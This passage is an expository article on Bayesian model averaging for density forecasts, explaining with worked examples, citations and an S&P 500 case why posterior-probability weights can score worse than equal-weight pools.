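# Bayesian model averaging for density forecasts: why it can do worse than equal weights

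## How Bayesian model averaging builds one forecast distribution from several

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for combining several forecasts into one. Each model supplies a full probability distribution for some future quantity, such as next quarter's economic growth or tomorrow's temperature. BMA takes a weighted average of these distributions, where each model's weight is the probability that it is the true one, given the data so far. The obvious alternative is to give every model the same weight. In a number of published comparisons, equal weights scored better, even though BMA uses the data to tell good models from bad ones and equal weighting does not. Much of the explanation lies in how BMA calculates its weights and what it assumes in doing so.

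### Density forecasts

A density forecast gives a full probability distribution for the outcome, while a point forecast gives a single number. *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) uses as its leading example the Bank of England's "fan chart" for inflation and GDP growth, which the Bank has published every quarter since 1996. If today's economic circumstances occurred 100 times, the Bank's policy committee would expect growth to fall in the darkest band 30 times and somewhere inside the fan 90 times. A reader can calculate a mean, an interval or the probability of a recession from such a forecast, but can't work out the full distribution from the mean alone.

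A statistical model's density forecast assumes that the model's equations are right. In their tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues object to the usual practice of picking one model and then proceeding as if it had generated the data. This practice makes the forecast overconfident because it ignores uncertainty about which model to pick. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) includes that uncertainty by treating the identity of the true model as another unknown with its own probability distribution.

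### From priors to a mixture

A forecaster has $T$ observations, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, and $n$ models, $M_1, \dots, M_n$, for forecasting an outcome $\tilde y$. Each model $M_k$ has unknown parameters $\theta_k$, such as the slopes of a regression and the size of its errors. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, and Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describe the same method. The forecaster starts with a prior probability $P(M_k)$ for each model, often $1/n$, and a prior density $p(\theta_k \mid M_k)$ for each model's parameters.

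Next comes each model's own forecast, its predictive density:

$$p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta_k, y, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid y, M_k)\, d\theta_k .$$

The first factor under the integral is the forecast the model would make if its parameters were exactly $\theta_k$. The second is the posterior density of the parameters, which measures how plausible those values are given the data. Integrating averages the forecast over all parameter values, so it does not depend on a single estimate. The integral rarely has a closed-form solution, so in practice a computer draws many parameter values from the posterior and averages the forecasts they imply.

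The weights need a different quantity, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) the model gave to the observed data, averaged over its prior for the parameters:

$$p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k .$$

Here $p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)$ is the likelihood, the density of the data under the parameter values $\theta_k$. This average uses the *prior* distribution of $\theta_k$, from before any data are seen. Spreading the prior over many badly fitting values lowers the average, even if a few values fit very well.

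Bayes' theorem then turns marginal likelihoods into posterior model probabilities, and these are the weights in the final mixture:

$$P(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(y \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}, \qquad
p_{\text{BMA}}(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} P(M_k \mid y)\; p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k).$$

The denominator sums over all models $j$, so the weights sum to one. If two models have equal prior probabilities, the ratio of their weights equals the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor.

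A linear pool is a weighted average of predictive densities, with non-negative weights $w_k$ that sum to one. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast combinations* that BMA has this form. The equal-weight pool does too, with $w_k = 1/n$. When both combine the same predictive densities, they differ only in their weights, so if BMA forecasts worse, the weights are the reason.

### Two models, worked through

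Suppose there are two models. After integrating out its parameters, the first forecasts a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, written N(2,1), and the second forecasts N(4,1). Their log marginal likelihoods are −50 and −52, and their prior probabilities are equal. The first model's weight is then

$$\frac{e^{-50}}{e^{-50}+e^{-52}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88,$$

and the second gets 0.12. Only the gap of 2 counts. Log marginal likelihoods of −1,050 and −1,052 would give the same weights.

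The two pools can be compared by their log scores. A forecast's log score is the natural logarithm of its density at the outcome that occurred, and a higher score is better. If the outcome is 4, the density is 0.054 under N(2,1) and 0.399 under N(4,1). The BMA density is 0.88 × 0.054 + 0.12 × 0.399, or about 0.095, which gives a log score of −2.35.

| | BMA | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on N(2,1) and N(4,1) | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
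| Mean | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| Variance | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Probability of an outcome above 5 | 2% | 8% |
| Log score if the outcome is 2 | −1.03 | −1.49 |
| Log score if the outcome is 4 | −2.35 | −1.49 |

BMA beats the equal-weight pool by 0.46 when the outcome equals the favoured model's mean, 2, and trails it by 0.87 when the outcome equals the other model's mean. If these were the only possible outcomes, BMA would break even when 2 occurred about 65% of the time. If 2 occurred 88% of the time, BMA would beat the pool by about 0.30 per forecast on average. If the two outcomes were equally common, it would trail by about 0.21. Whether BMA does better therefore depends on whether 0.88 is a sound estimate of how often the favoured model will be the one to trust.

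Each new outcome adds its log score to a model's log marginal likelihood. An outcome of 4 adds −2.92 to the first model's total and −0.92 to the second's. This single observation cancels the first model's lead, leaving both totals at −52.92 and both weights at 0.50.

The weights also depend on the priors for each model's parameters. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1 and whose prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and scale 10. That prior is already nearly flat over this range, so widening its scale to 100 hardly changes the model's forecasts, but it cuts the marginal likelihood by a factor of roughly ten. The same cut would lower the first model's log marginal likelihood by 2.3 and its weight from 0.88 to about 0.42. The second model would then get more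 weight than the first, even though the data are the same and the two forecasts are almost the same. Steel warns that the weights remain this sensitive to the prior as the sample grows.

### Why the mean is not enough

Most of the older research on combining forecasts deals with point forecasts, and its lessons do not carry over automatically. If model $k$'s predictive distribution has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, a linear pool has mean and variance

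$$\mu = \sum_k w_k \mu_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2 .$$

The mean of the combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' means, as in point forecasting. Its variance is the weighted average of the models' variances plus a term for the disagreement between their means. In the worked example, the models' own variances contribute 1 under any weights, and disagreement adds 0.42 under BMA and 1.00 under equal weights.

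Disagreement among the models mostly helps a point forecast, because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel. It also widens the combined density forecast, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the common strategy of seeking out diverse forecasts can improve the point forecast but harm the density forecast. The extra width makes the pool too wide if each model's uncertainty is already correct, but it may help if the models are overconfident.

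Weights can also change a forecast distribution substantially without changing its mean. Suppose two models forecast N(0,1) and N(0,9), which have the same mean but different variances. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the pool has variance 1.8 and a 1.8% probability of a value more than 4 from zero. With equal weights, the variance is 5 and that probability is 9.1%. The squared errors of the two pools' mean forecasts are identical, but the difference in tail probability matters to anyone setting aside capital against large losses.

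### Scores and calibration

A fair comparison of density forecasts needs a score that forecasters cannot improve by misreporting their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The log score is strictly proper. Scoring by the density itself, without the logarithm, is not proper because it rewards forecasters for concentrating probability around the peak of their distribution.

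The log score looks only at the density at the realised value, so probability placed just beside that value earns nothing. Its penalty has no floor either, and a forecast that gave the outcome a density of zero scores minus infinity. The usual alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, \tilde y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge \tilde y\}\bigr)^2 dx .$$

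$F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no greater than $x$, and $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge \tilde y\}$ equals 1 when $x$ is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. In this form, lower is better. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. In the worked example, BMA has a CRPS of 0.28 when the outcome is 2 and 1.21 when it is 4, while the equal-weight pool has 0.60 in both cases, so the ranking is the same as with the log score. The two scores can also rank forecasts differently. When a normal forecast misses badly, the log-score penalty grows with the square of the miss, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it. A handful of surprises can therefore determine which method does better on the log score without determining which does better on the CRPS.

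Papers use different sign conventions for scores. Gneiting and Raftery define the CRPS with a minus sign so that higher is better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) treats lower scores as better and notes that most recent literature does the same.

Scores rank forecasts, while calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events with a stated probability of 30% should happen 30% of the time. The standard check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, $F(\tilde y)$. An outcome of 4 has a PIT of 0.92 under BMA in the example and 0.74 under equal weights. We can learn almost nothing from a single value, but over many forecasts, the PIT values of a calibrated forecaster spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they crowd towards both ends, the forecasts are too narrow,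 and if they bunch in the middle, the forecasts are too wide.

A forecast can be calibrated but too vague to be useful. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the aim as maximising sharpness (how concentrated the forecast distribution is) subject to calibration. Proper scores like the two above reward both.

### Is one of the models true?

Posterior model probabilities sum to one over the models on the list, which makes sense only if one of those models is true. Statisticians call this setting M-closed. The true model is on the list, though nobody knows which one it is. In the M-open setting, the process that generated the data is not on the list, and the forecaster cannot write it down. Yao and colleagues also describe an in-between case, M-complete, in which the forecaster has a true model in mind but works with simpler ones for convenience. The distinction that matters for comparing weights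 is whether the list contains the true model.

In the M-closed setting, no other weights can have a higher expected log score than BMA's. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) argues that this is because the BMA mixture is then the forecaster's actual belief about the next outcome and the log score is strictly proper. But the expectation is taken under the forecaster's own beliefs. Yao and colleagues make the same condition explicit, stating that BMA is optimal if the prior is correct and performance is averaged over all the models and parameter values the prior allows.

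If the set doesn't contain the true model, the weights are calculated in the same way, but the guarantee no longer holds. The weights then reflect which of several wrong models has fitted best so far, and with enough data they converge on a single one. Users may not notice that they have assumed the true model is in the set. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), widely available BMA software typically applies a non-informative prior to the set of models by default, based on that assumption.

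Steel accepts that M-open is the realistic setting in economics and is not much concerned by it. He treats the prior over models as a belief about which are "useful proxies" for the true process, and he cites the statistician Edward George's argument that a mixture can approximate processes outside the list of models better than any single model on it. This is a good reason to prefer BMA to picking one model, but it gives little reason to prefer BMA to equal weights, because the equal-weight pool is also a mixture.

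### Two methods with one name

Weather forecasters use "BMA" for a different method. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, started from an ensemble, a set of runs of a weather model from different initial conditions. Each run yields a single number. They corrected each number for bias, put a normal distribution around it, and mixed the distributions. They called the mixture weights posterior probabilities that each member was the best, but estimated them by maximum likelihood from recent forecasts and outcomes, without a prior or marginal likelihood. The name "ensemble BMA" distinguishes this method from BMA proper.

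The difference goes deeper than the estimation technique. Write $p_k(y_t)$ for the density that model or member $k$ gave to outcome $y_t$ in advance. With prior probabilities $P(M_k)$, BMA proper rests on the first of these expressions, while ensemble BMA chooses its weights $w_k$ to maximise the second:

$$\sum_k P(M_k) \prod_t p_k(y_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \prod_t \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_t).$$

Under the first expression, one unknown model generated the whole record. Under the second, a different member may be best on each occasion, and a member's weight is the share of occasions on which it is best. The logarithm of the second expression is the pool's total log score over the training data, so ensemble BMA in effect chooses its weights to maximize that score, whereas BMA proper sets its weights without using the pool's performance.

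Wang and colleagues note that posterior model probabilities take no account of correlations among the forecasts, whereas ensemble BMA weights do. In Raftery and colleagues' five-member temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, the third most accurate member over the training period received the lowest weight, 0.03. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a slightly better member and so added very little. The least accurate member received 0.08. A good or poor result for ensemble BMA is therefore not automatically evidence for or against posterior model probabilities.

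### What counts as doing well

Published comparisons set BMA against several simple benchmarks, and a win over one may be weak evidence of a win over another. The main benchmark here is the equal-weight pool, which the US Survey of Professional Forecasters has used since 1968 to publish aggregate densities for inflation and output. It is also the hardest to dismiss, because equal weights have matched or beaten estimated weights for point forecasts so often that economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that estimating weights adds error, which can cancel the gain from better weights.

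The best single model is a second benchmark, but a researcher who picks it after seeing all the outcomes has information that no forecaster had at the time. A combination can therefore forecast worse than that model and still have been the sensible choice.

Weather researchers often use climatology, the distribution of past outcomes for the place and season. For the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, it would be a smoothed record of past maxima on that date. Climatology is calibrated by construction and usually far from sharp. It commonly serves as the reference in a skill score, which for the CRPS is

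$$\text{CRPSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{CRPS of the forecast}}{\text{CRPS of the reference}} .$$

A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast no better than the reference gets 0, and higher is better.

The choice of benchmark can change how a result should be interpreted. Raftery and colleagues found that the 90% intervals of ensemble BMA for temperature in the Pacific Northwest contained 90.0% of outcomes and were 66% shorter than those from climatology. The mean of the mixture had a root-mean-square error 8% below that of the plain ensemble mean and 7% below that of the best member, but neither of those benchmarks had the bias correction that ensemble BMA applies. Its error was only about 2% below that of the best bias-corrected member. The point-forecast comparison did not include an equal-weight average of the five corrected forecasts, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the weights and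 how much from the correction.

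## How posterior model weights behave in short and long samples

The marginal likelihood does not look like a measure of forecasting performance, because it averages the density of the whole record over a prior. But the chain rule of probability splits it into a series of forecasts:

$$\log p(y \mid M_k) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M_k).$$

Each term is the log score of a one-step-ahead forecast. The forecaster updates the model's parameters on the data up to time $t-1$ and then evaluates the forecast density at $y_t$. The first forecast uses no data, so it depends entirely on the prior. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, show that when the order of the observations carries no information, the sum of these terms is also a sum of cross-validation scores (scores for data left out of the fitting) over left-out sets of every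 size. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) notes that, oddly, the left-out set in this interpretation can be the whole dataset.

### Adding up score differences

Write $p_k(y_t)$ for the density that model $k$ gave to $y_t$ in advance. The log of the ratio of two models' weights, their log posterior odds, is then

$$\log\frac{P(M_1 \mid y)}{P(M_2 \mid y)} = \log\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t, \qquad d_t = \log p_1(y_t) - \log p_2(y_t).$$

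If the differences $d_t$ are independent with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, their sum over $T$ periods has mean $T\mu$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{T}$. The better model's expected lead therefore grows in proportion to $T$, while the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

Suppose the outcomes are independent draws from N(0.1,1). Model A always forecasts N(0.25,1) and model B always forecasts N(−0.25,1), so both are wrong, but A is closer to the truth. Then $d_t = y_t/2$, which has mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.5. With equal prior probabilities, the log odds in favour of A behave as follows.

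| | After 40 observations | After 400 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the log odds | 2 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the log odds | 3.2 | 10 |
| Chance that B, the worse model, leads | 26% | 2% |
| Chance that one model has over 99% of the weight | 22% | 95% |

Forty observations are ten years of quarterly data, which is short but not unusual in macroeconomics. At the mean log odds of 2, A's weight is 0.88, but within one standard deviation of that mean it ranges from 0.24 to 0.99. After 400 observations, the weights are usually close to 0 or 1. Even if the log odds are one standard deviation below their mean, B's weight is less than 1 in 20,000.

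The forecasts are the same at 400 observations as at 40, and A's density at the outcome is still only about 5% higher than B's in a typical period. The extra data have made it much clearer which model is closer to the truth, and the posterior weights reflect that evidence rather than the best way to mix the two. Here the optimal pool, which maximises the log score of the mixture, would give A about 0.7 and B about 0.3 however long the record became, because that brings the mean of the mixture close to 0.1. Geweke and Amisano (2011), in *Optimal prediction pools*, find that the optimal pool usually includes several models, even though exactly one ends up with all the posterior probability.

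### What the prior does to a short record

The sum of log scores explains why, in the earlier example, a tenfold wider prior cut a model's marginal likelihood about tenfold but hardly changed its forecasts. The wider prior makes the model's earliest forecasts about ten times as wide, so their density at the outcome is far lower. After a few observations narrow the parameter's likely range, the forecasts under the two priors are almost identical. The model's total log score therefore stays about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) lower under the wider prior.

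In the example above, A needs 46 observations on average to build up a lead of 2.3. A loss of that size can therefore decide the weights after 40 observations, but it matters little after 400, when the average lead is 20. This is consistent with Steel's warning that sensitivity to the prior does not fade as the sample grows, because the factor of ten stays in the odds permanently but has no visible effect on a weight that is already close to one. If two models forecast about equally well, neither builds up a large lead, and the prior can still matter in a very long sample.

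Fong and Holmes simulate 100 observations from a straight line with known error variance. They compare constant, linear and quadratic models, and vary the standard deviation of the normal prior on the coefficients other than the intercept. The table shows the models' log marginal likelihoods and the weights these imply under equal prior probabilities. It also shows the models' scores, rescaled to 100 observations, when the first 10% of the data in each random ordering are used only for training.

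| | Constant | Straight line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood, prior s.d. 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| Implied weight | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| Log marginal likelihood, prior s.d. 100 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| Implied weight | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| Score after training, prior s.d. 1 | −153.80 | −150.77 | −151.90 |
| Score after training, prior s.d. 100 | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

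Widening the prior a hundredfold lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, for each affected coefficient. As a result, the true model's weight falls from 77% to 12%. If the model is first trained on just ten observations, the same widening changes its score by only 0.14, and it still ranks first.

There is also no agreed default prior. In linear regression, many researchers use a prior in which a single number, $g$, scales the variance of all the coefficients. Steel shows that each extra variable then divides a model's odds by roughly $\sqrt{1+g}$, before accounting for any improvement in fit. The standard choices he lists for $g$ include the number of observations and the square of the number of candidate variables. A much-used dataset on economic growth has 72 countries and 41 candidate variables, so each extra variable divides the odds by about 8.5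 under the first choice and 41 under the second. An extremely large $g$ favours the model with no variables, whatever the data. Steel prefers to put a prior distribution on $g$, which makes the results depend less on a single arbitrary value.

### Leaving out the first forecasts

A more direct remedy is to drop the early terms from the sum. The forecaster uses the first $m$ observations only to train the models and bases the weights on the rest:

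$$w_k \propto P(M_k) \prod_{t=m+1}^{T} p_k(y_t).$$

The product is called the predictive likelihood. In *Forecast Combination and Model Averaging Using Predictive Measures*, Eklund and Karlsson (2007) propose using it to combine forecasts and argue that it protects better against overfitting when the priors are uninformative. Only the weights lose the first $m$ observations, since each model still estimates its parameters from the full record when it makes the actual forecast.

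Using observations for training leaves fewer for judging the models. If the first 12 of 40 observations in the example of A and B go to training, the chance that the worse model leads rises from 26% to 30%. A and B have no parameters to estimate, so training does not improve their forecasts. Training can be worthwhile for models with many parameters and vague priors, but the forecaster has to choose $m$, and there is no settled rule for doing so. Fong and Holmes suggest training on 10% or 50% of the data. In Eklund and Karlsson's simulations with stable relationships, the method did best when about 70% of the data remained for judging the models, and it did worse than ordinary BMA when only a few observations remained.

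Their application to Swedish inflation shows how large the gain can be. For forecasts four quarters ahead between 1999 and 2003, the root-mean-square error was 0.94 with predictive-likelihood weights and 1.52 with the marginal-likelihood weights of ordinary BMA. Ordinary BMA did much worse than simply assuming that inflation would not change, which gave an error of 1.03. However, these are errors of point forecasts over only 20 quarters, and they don't show how much the density forecasts improved.

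### Strong support for the worse model

Removing the effect of the prior does not make the weights trustworthy if every model is wrong. When one model is true, BMA can strongly favour another in only a small share of samples. Suppose $M_1$ is true. The ratio $p(y \mid M_2)/p(y \mid M_1)$ has an expected value of 1, because averaging it over data from $M_1$ integrates the density $p(y \mid M_2)$. Since the ratio is also non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches 99 with probability at most 1/99. With two models and equal priors, the false model therefore gets over 99% of the weight in at most about 1% of samples, whatever their length.

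This limit disappears when neither model is true. In the example of A and B, the worse model has over 99% of the weight in 1.9% of samples of 40 observations, 2.8% of samples of 92 and 0.7% of samples of 400. The risk of such a high weight on the worse model rises before it falls because the noise in the sum must first become large enough to produce extreme weights.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, study much worse cases. In the simplest, the data are tosses of a fair coin, and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, so they are equally wrong. Each head moves the log odds by 0.41 towards the second model, and each tail moves them by the same amount towards the first, so the log odds wander without settling. In 27% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, neither model has more than 99% of the weight. This share falls to 9% for 10,000 tosses and 0.9% for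 a million. In very large datasets, BMA puts nearly all the weight on one model half the time and on the other model the rest of the time. An equal-weight pool of the two would give heads the correct probability of 0.5.

Yang and Zhu then change the first model's probability from 0.4 to 0.42, which makes it slightly less wrong than the second. Its weight approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows, but in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses the worse model has more than 99% of the weight. The frequency of such errors stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The better model's score lead grows by an average of 0.0074 per toss with a standard deviation of 0.36, so after 1,000 tosses the lead averages 7.4 with a standard deviation of 11.5.

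The weights are not erratic in this way if the models err in the same direction. When Yang and Zhu compare 0.42 with 0.4, the better model dominates. Its average gain per toss is still 0.0074, since 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from the truth, but the standard deviation is only 0.04 because the two models make nearly the same forecasts. The contrast between the models therefore makes the weights erratic, not the size of their errors.

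Yang and Zhu's interest in the problem comes from biology, where Bayesian analyses routinely give evolutionary trees probabilities close to 100%. In one of their simulations, the true tree was among the candidates but the assumed process of genetic change was wrong. The share of datasets in which a wrong tree received a probability over 99% rose from 3.8% with 1,000 sites of genetic sequence to 16.6% with 10,000.

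Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, derive a formula for how much the log Bayes factor varies from one dataset to another. They take two linear regressions with normal errors and the same known error variance $\sigma^2$, and let the true error variance be $\sigma_*^2$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma_*^4}{2\sigma^4}\,\lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert_F^2 .$$

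Here $B_{12}$ is the Bayes factor, and $\hat\mu_k$ is the vector of model $k$'s best approximations to the true means. The matrix $H_k$ turns the observed outcomes into the model's fitted values, and the squared norm of $H_1 - H_2$ measures the flexibility that the two models do not share. Models A and B have no free parameters, so the second term is zero. Their means differ by 0.5 in each period, so the formula gives a variance of $0.25T$, as before.

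According to the formula, the weights will be unstable if the models approximate the truth in very different ways, if each is flexible in its own way, or if they understate the noise in the data. The last condition is especially relevant to density forecasting. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the first term is four times as large and the second sixteen times, so overconfident models also tend to produce overconfident weights. Oelrich and colleagues also point out that a small set of sharply different models, which forecasters might choose to cover the possibilities, is the kind most likely to produce unstable weights.

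Oelrich and colleagues also re-examine two published applications. The first is Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's model of the economy, which explains seven macroeconomic series and is a starting point for many central banks. Smets and Wouters compared it with eight restricted variants, one of which received a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues drew 1,000 artificial datasets by resampling blocks of the original data and recalculated the probabilities for each. Some model's probability exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the datasets, but five different models won at least once.

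The variants differ from the original only in fixing a parameter, so they look too similar for the theory to predict trouble. Oelrich and colleagues therefore extend the formula to several series at once. They find that a disagreement between models matters most when it concerns a combination of variables whose variability the models understate. One such combination can give two mostly similar models very different scores.

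In the other application, brain scans of 25 people listening to speech are used to infer which of three brain regions receives the sound first. The original analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the subjects, most of the resulting datasets supported that region, but a noticeable share conclusively supported a different one, and few gave weak or inconclusive evidence.

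Economists and weather forecasters need weights that work for outcomes they have not yet seen. For them, a weight that another sample of the same length could easily have reversed is a poor guide, even if it was calculated correctly. One can defend such a weight as a statement about only the data in hand. Yang and Zhu discuss a similar defence, that the user is at fault for leaving the true model off the list. Adding a fair coin to the list would solve the problem in the coin example, but economists and weather forecasters can't add the true process to theirs.

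### BMA's guarantee against the best model

Despite all this, BMA has a strong guarantee that requires no true model. Suppose the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every outcome. The density that BMA gives to the next outcome is then a ratio:

$$p_{\text{BMA}}(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) = \frac{\sum_k P(M_k)\, p(y_1,\dots,y_t \mid M_k)}{\sum_k P(M_k)\, p(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1} \mid M_k)} .$$

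The numerator in one period is the denominator in the next. When we multiply the densities for all $T$ periods, everything cancels except the final numerator and the first denominator, which is 1. Taking logarithms gives BMA's total log score:

$$S_{\text{BMA}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{n} P(M_k)\, p(y \mid M_k).$$

So BMA's total log score is the log of the prior-weighted average of the marginal likelihoods. With equal priors on $n$ models, this is the log of a plain average. An average of positive numbers cannot exceed the largest of them and cannot be less than $1/n$ of it. If $S_{\max}$ is the total log score of the best model, then

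$$S_{\max} - \log n \;\le\; S_{\text{BMA}} \;\le\; S_{\max}.$$

With equal prior weights, the most that BMA can lose to the best model in total log score is 0.69 with two models, 2.3 with ten and 4.6 with a hundred, however long the record. With ten models and 400 periods, that is less than 0.006 per period. This limit holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even if all the models are wrong and the process keeps changing, and the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance which model will turn out best. Anyone whose main worry is relying on a bad model has a good reason to use BMA.

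The guarantee covers only the log scores of one-step-ahead forecasts, not the CRPS, and it applies from the point when the weights were equal. If a comparison starts later, the weights at that point replace the prior, and BMA can trail a model by as much as the negative log of that model's starting weight. In the example of A and B, B's log odds are typically about −20 after 400 observations. If the economy then changed so that B became the better model, BMA's total log score over the following periods could fall up to about 20 behind B's before the weights adjusted, which is why some forecasters discount old data.

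There is also a short proof that BMA has the best expected log score when the set of models and the priors are right. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, give it for an unknown parameter, and the same steps work when the unknown is the model. Let $D(p \,\|\, q)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected loss in log score from forecasting $q$ when the outcome comes from $p$. With posterior weights $w_k$, any forecast $q$ satisfies

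$$\sum_k w_k\, D(p_k \,\|\, q) = \sum_k w_k\, D(p_k \,\|\, p_{\text{BMA}}) + D(p_{\text{BMA}} \,\|\, q).$$

The left side is the expected loss of $q$, averaged over the models that might be true. The first term on the right is the same for every $q$, and the second is zero only if $q$ is the BMA forecast. The expected loss of an equal-weight pool therefore exceeds that of BMA by $D(p_{\text{BMA}} \,\|\, p_{\text{equal}})$. Steel reports related results for point forecasts and intervals under a similar assumption.

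### Equal weights can win by more and lose by more

Neither bound applies to the equal-weight pool. Its density at the outcome is at least $1/n$ of the best model's, so it can score up to $\log n$ below that model in every period. But the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs, so the pool's score in each period is at least the average of the models' scores. If different models do well at different times, the pool's total score can be higher than that of any single model.

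Two samples of 40 outcomes show both possibilities for the forecasts N(2,1) and N(4,1). In the first sample every outcome is 2, and in the second the outcomes alternate between 2 and 4. The table gives total log scores, with BMA starting from equal weights.

| | Every outcome is 2 | Outcomes alternate between 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| N(2,1) | −36.8 | −76.8 |
| N(4,1) | −116.8 | −76.8 |
| BMA | −37.5 | −76.8 |
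| Equal-weight pool | −59.4 | −59.4 |

When every outcome is 2, BMA scores 0.7 below the better model, and the equal-weight pool scores 22.6 below it. When the outcomes alternate, the pool beats both models by 17.4, while BMA only matches them. The first outcome raises BMA's weight on N(2,1) to 0.88, just before an outcome of 4 returns both weights to one half, and the cycle repeats.

Real forecasts rarely alternate so regularly, but the pool can also score higher than BMA when one model is consistently better than the other. In the example of A and B, the outcomes have a mean of 0.1, which is closer to the equal-weight pool's mean of 0 than to A's mean of 0.25. The pool's expected log score is higher than A's by about 0.006 per observation, or 2.3 over 400 observations, although chance differences of around 5 in either direction can hide this advantage in a single sample. By then BMA has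 usually put almost all its weight on A. If A were exactly right, with a true mean of 0.25, the pool would score about 12 lower than A over 400 observations, and BMA would score at most 0.69 lower. Equal weights have a higher expected score than A as long as the true mean is below about 0.12, roughly halfway between the pool's mean and A's.

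## Daily stock returns: six models and a long sample

An equal-weight pool that beats the better of two models in a short record may have done so by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation with daily stock returns, which provide thousands of forecasts to compare. Geweke and Amisano use daily returns to compare six models of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices, and to find the weights that would have given the best pool.

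### Six models and 7,324 forecasts

Each model forecasts the index's percentage return for the next trading day from the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years. The first forecast is for 15 December 1976 and the last for 16 December 2005. The models differ mainly in how they treat volatility, the typical size of daily moves, which is high in some periods and low in others.

| Model | How it describes returns | Total log score |
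|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Independent draws from one normal distribution | −10,570.80 |
| GARCH | Normal, with a variance that rises after large moves | −9,574.41 |
| EGARCH | Like GARCH, but price falls and rises can affect the variance differently | −9,549.41 |
| SV (stochastic volatility) | The variance follows a random path of its own | −9,460.93 |
| HMNM (hierarchical Markov normal mixture) | A mix of normal distributions that changes with a hidden state of the market | −9,336.60 |
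| t-GARCH | Like GARCH, but with a Student t distribution, which makes extreme returns more likely | −9,317.50 |

For the first three models, Geweke and Amisano plug maximum likelihood estimates of the parameters into the forecast. For the other three, they average over the posterior distribution of the parameters.

The best model, t-GARCH, leads HMNM by 19.1 in log score. That is only 0.0026 per day, so its density at the actual return was typically about 0.26% higher. But if the lead is treated as log posterior odds, t-GARCH is about 200 million times as probable as HMNM. These scores are not exactly log marginal likelihoods, because the forecasts use rolling windows and the scores leave out the early data. Geweke and Amisano still expect that a formal Bayesian comparison would overwhelmingly favour t-GARCH.

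### How the optimal pool sets its weights

The optimal pool takes the weights that maximise the log score of the mixture itself:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i(y_t), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1 .$$

With two models and a weight $w$ on the first, call this sum $f(w)$. Its first two derivatives are

$$f'(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_1(y_t) - p_2(y_t)}{w\,p_1(y_t) + (1-w)\,p_2(y_t)}, \qquad
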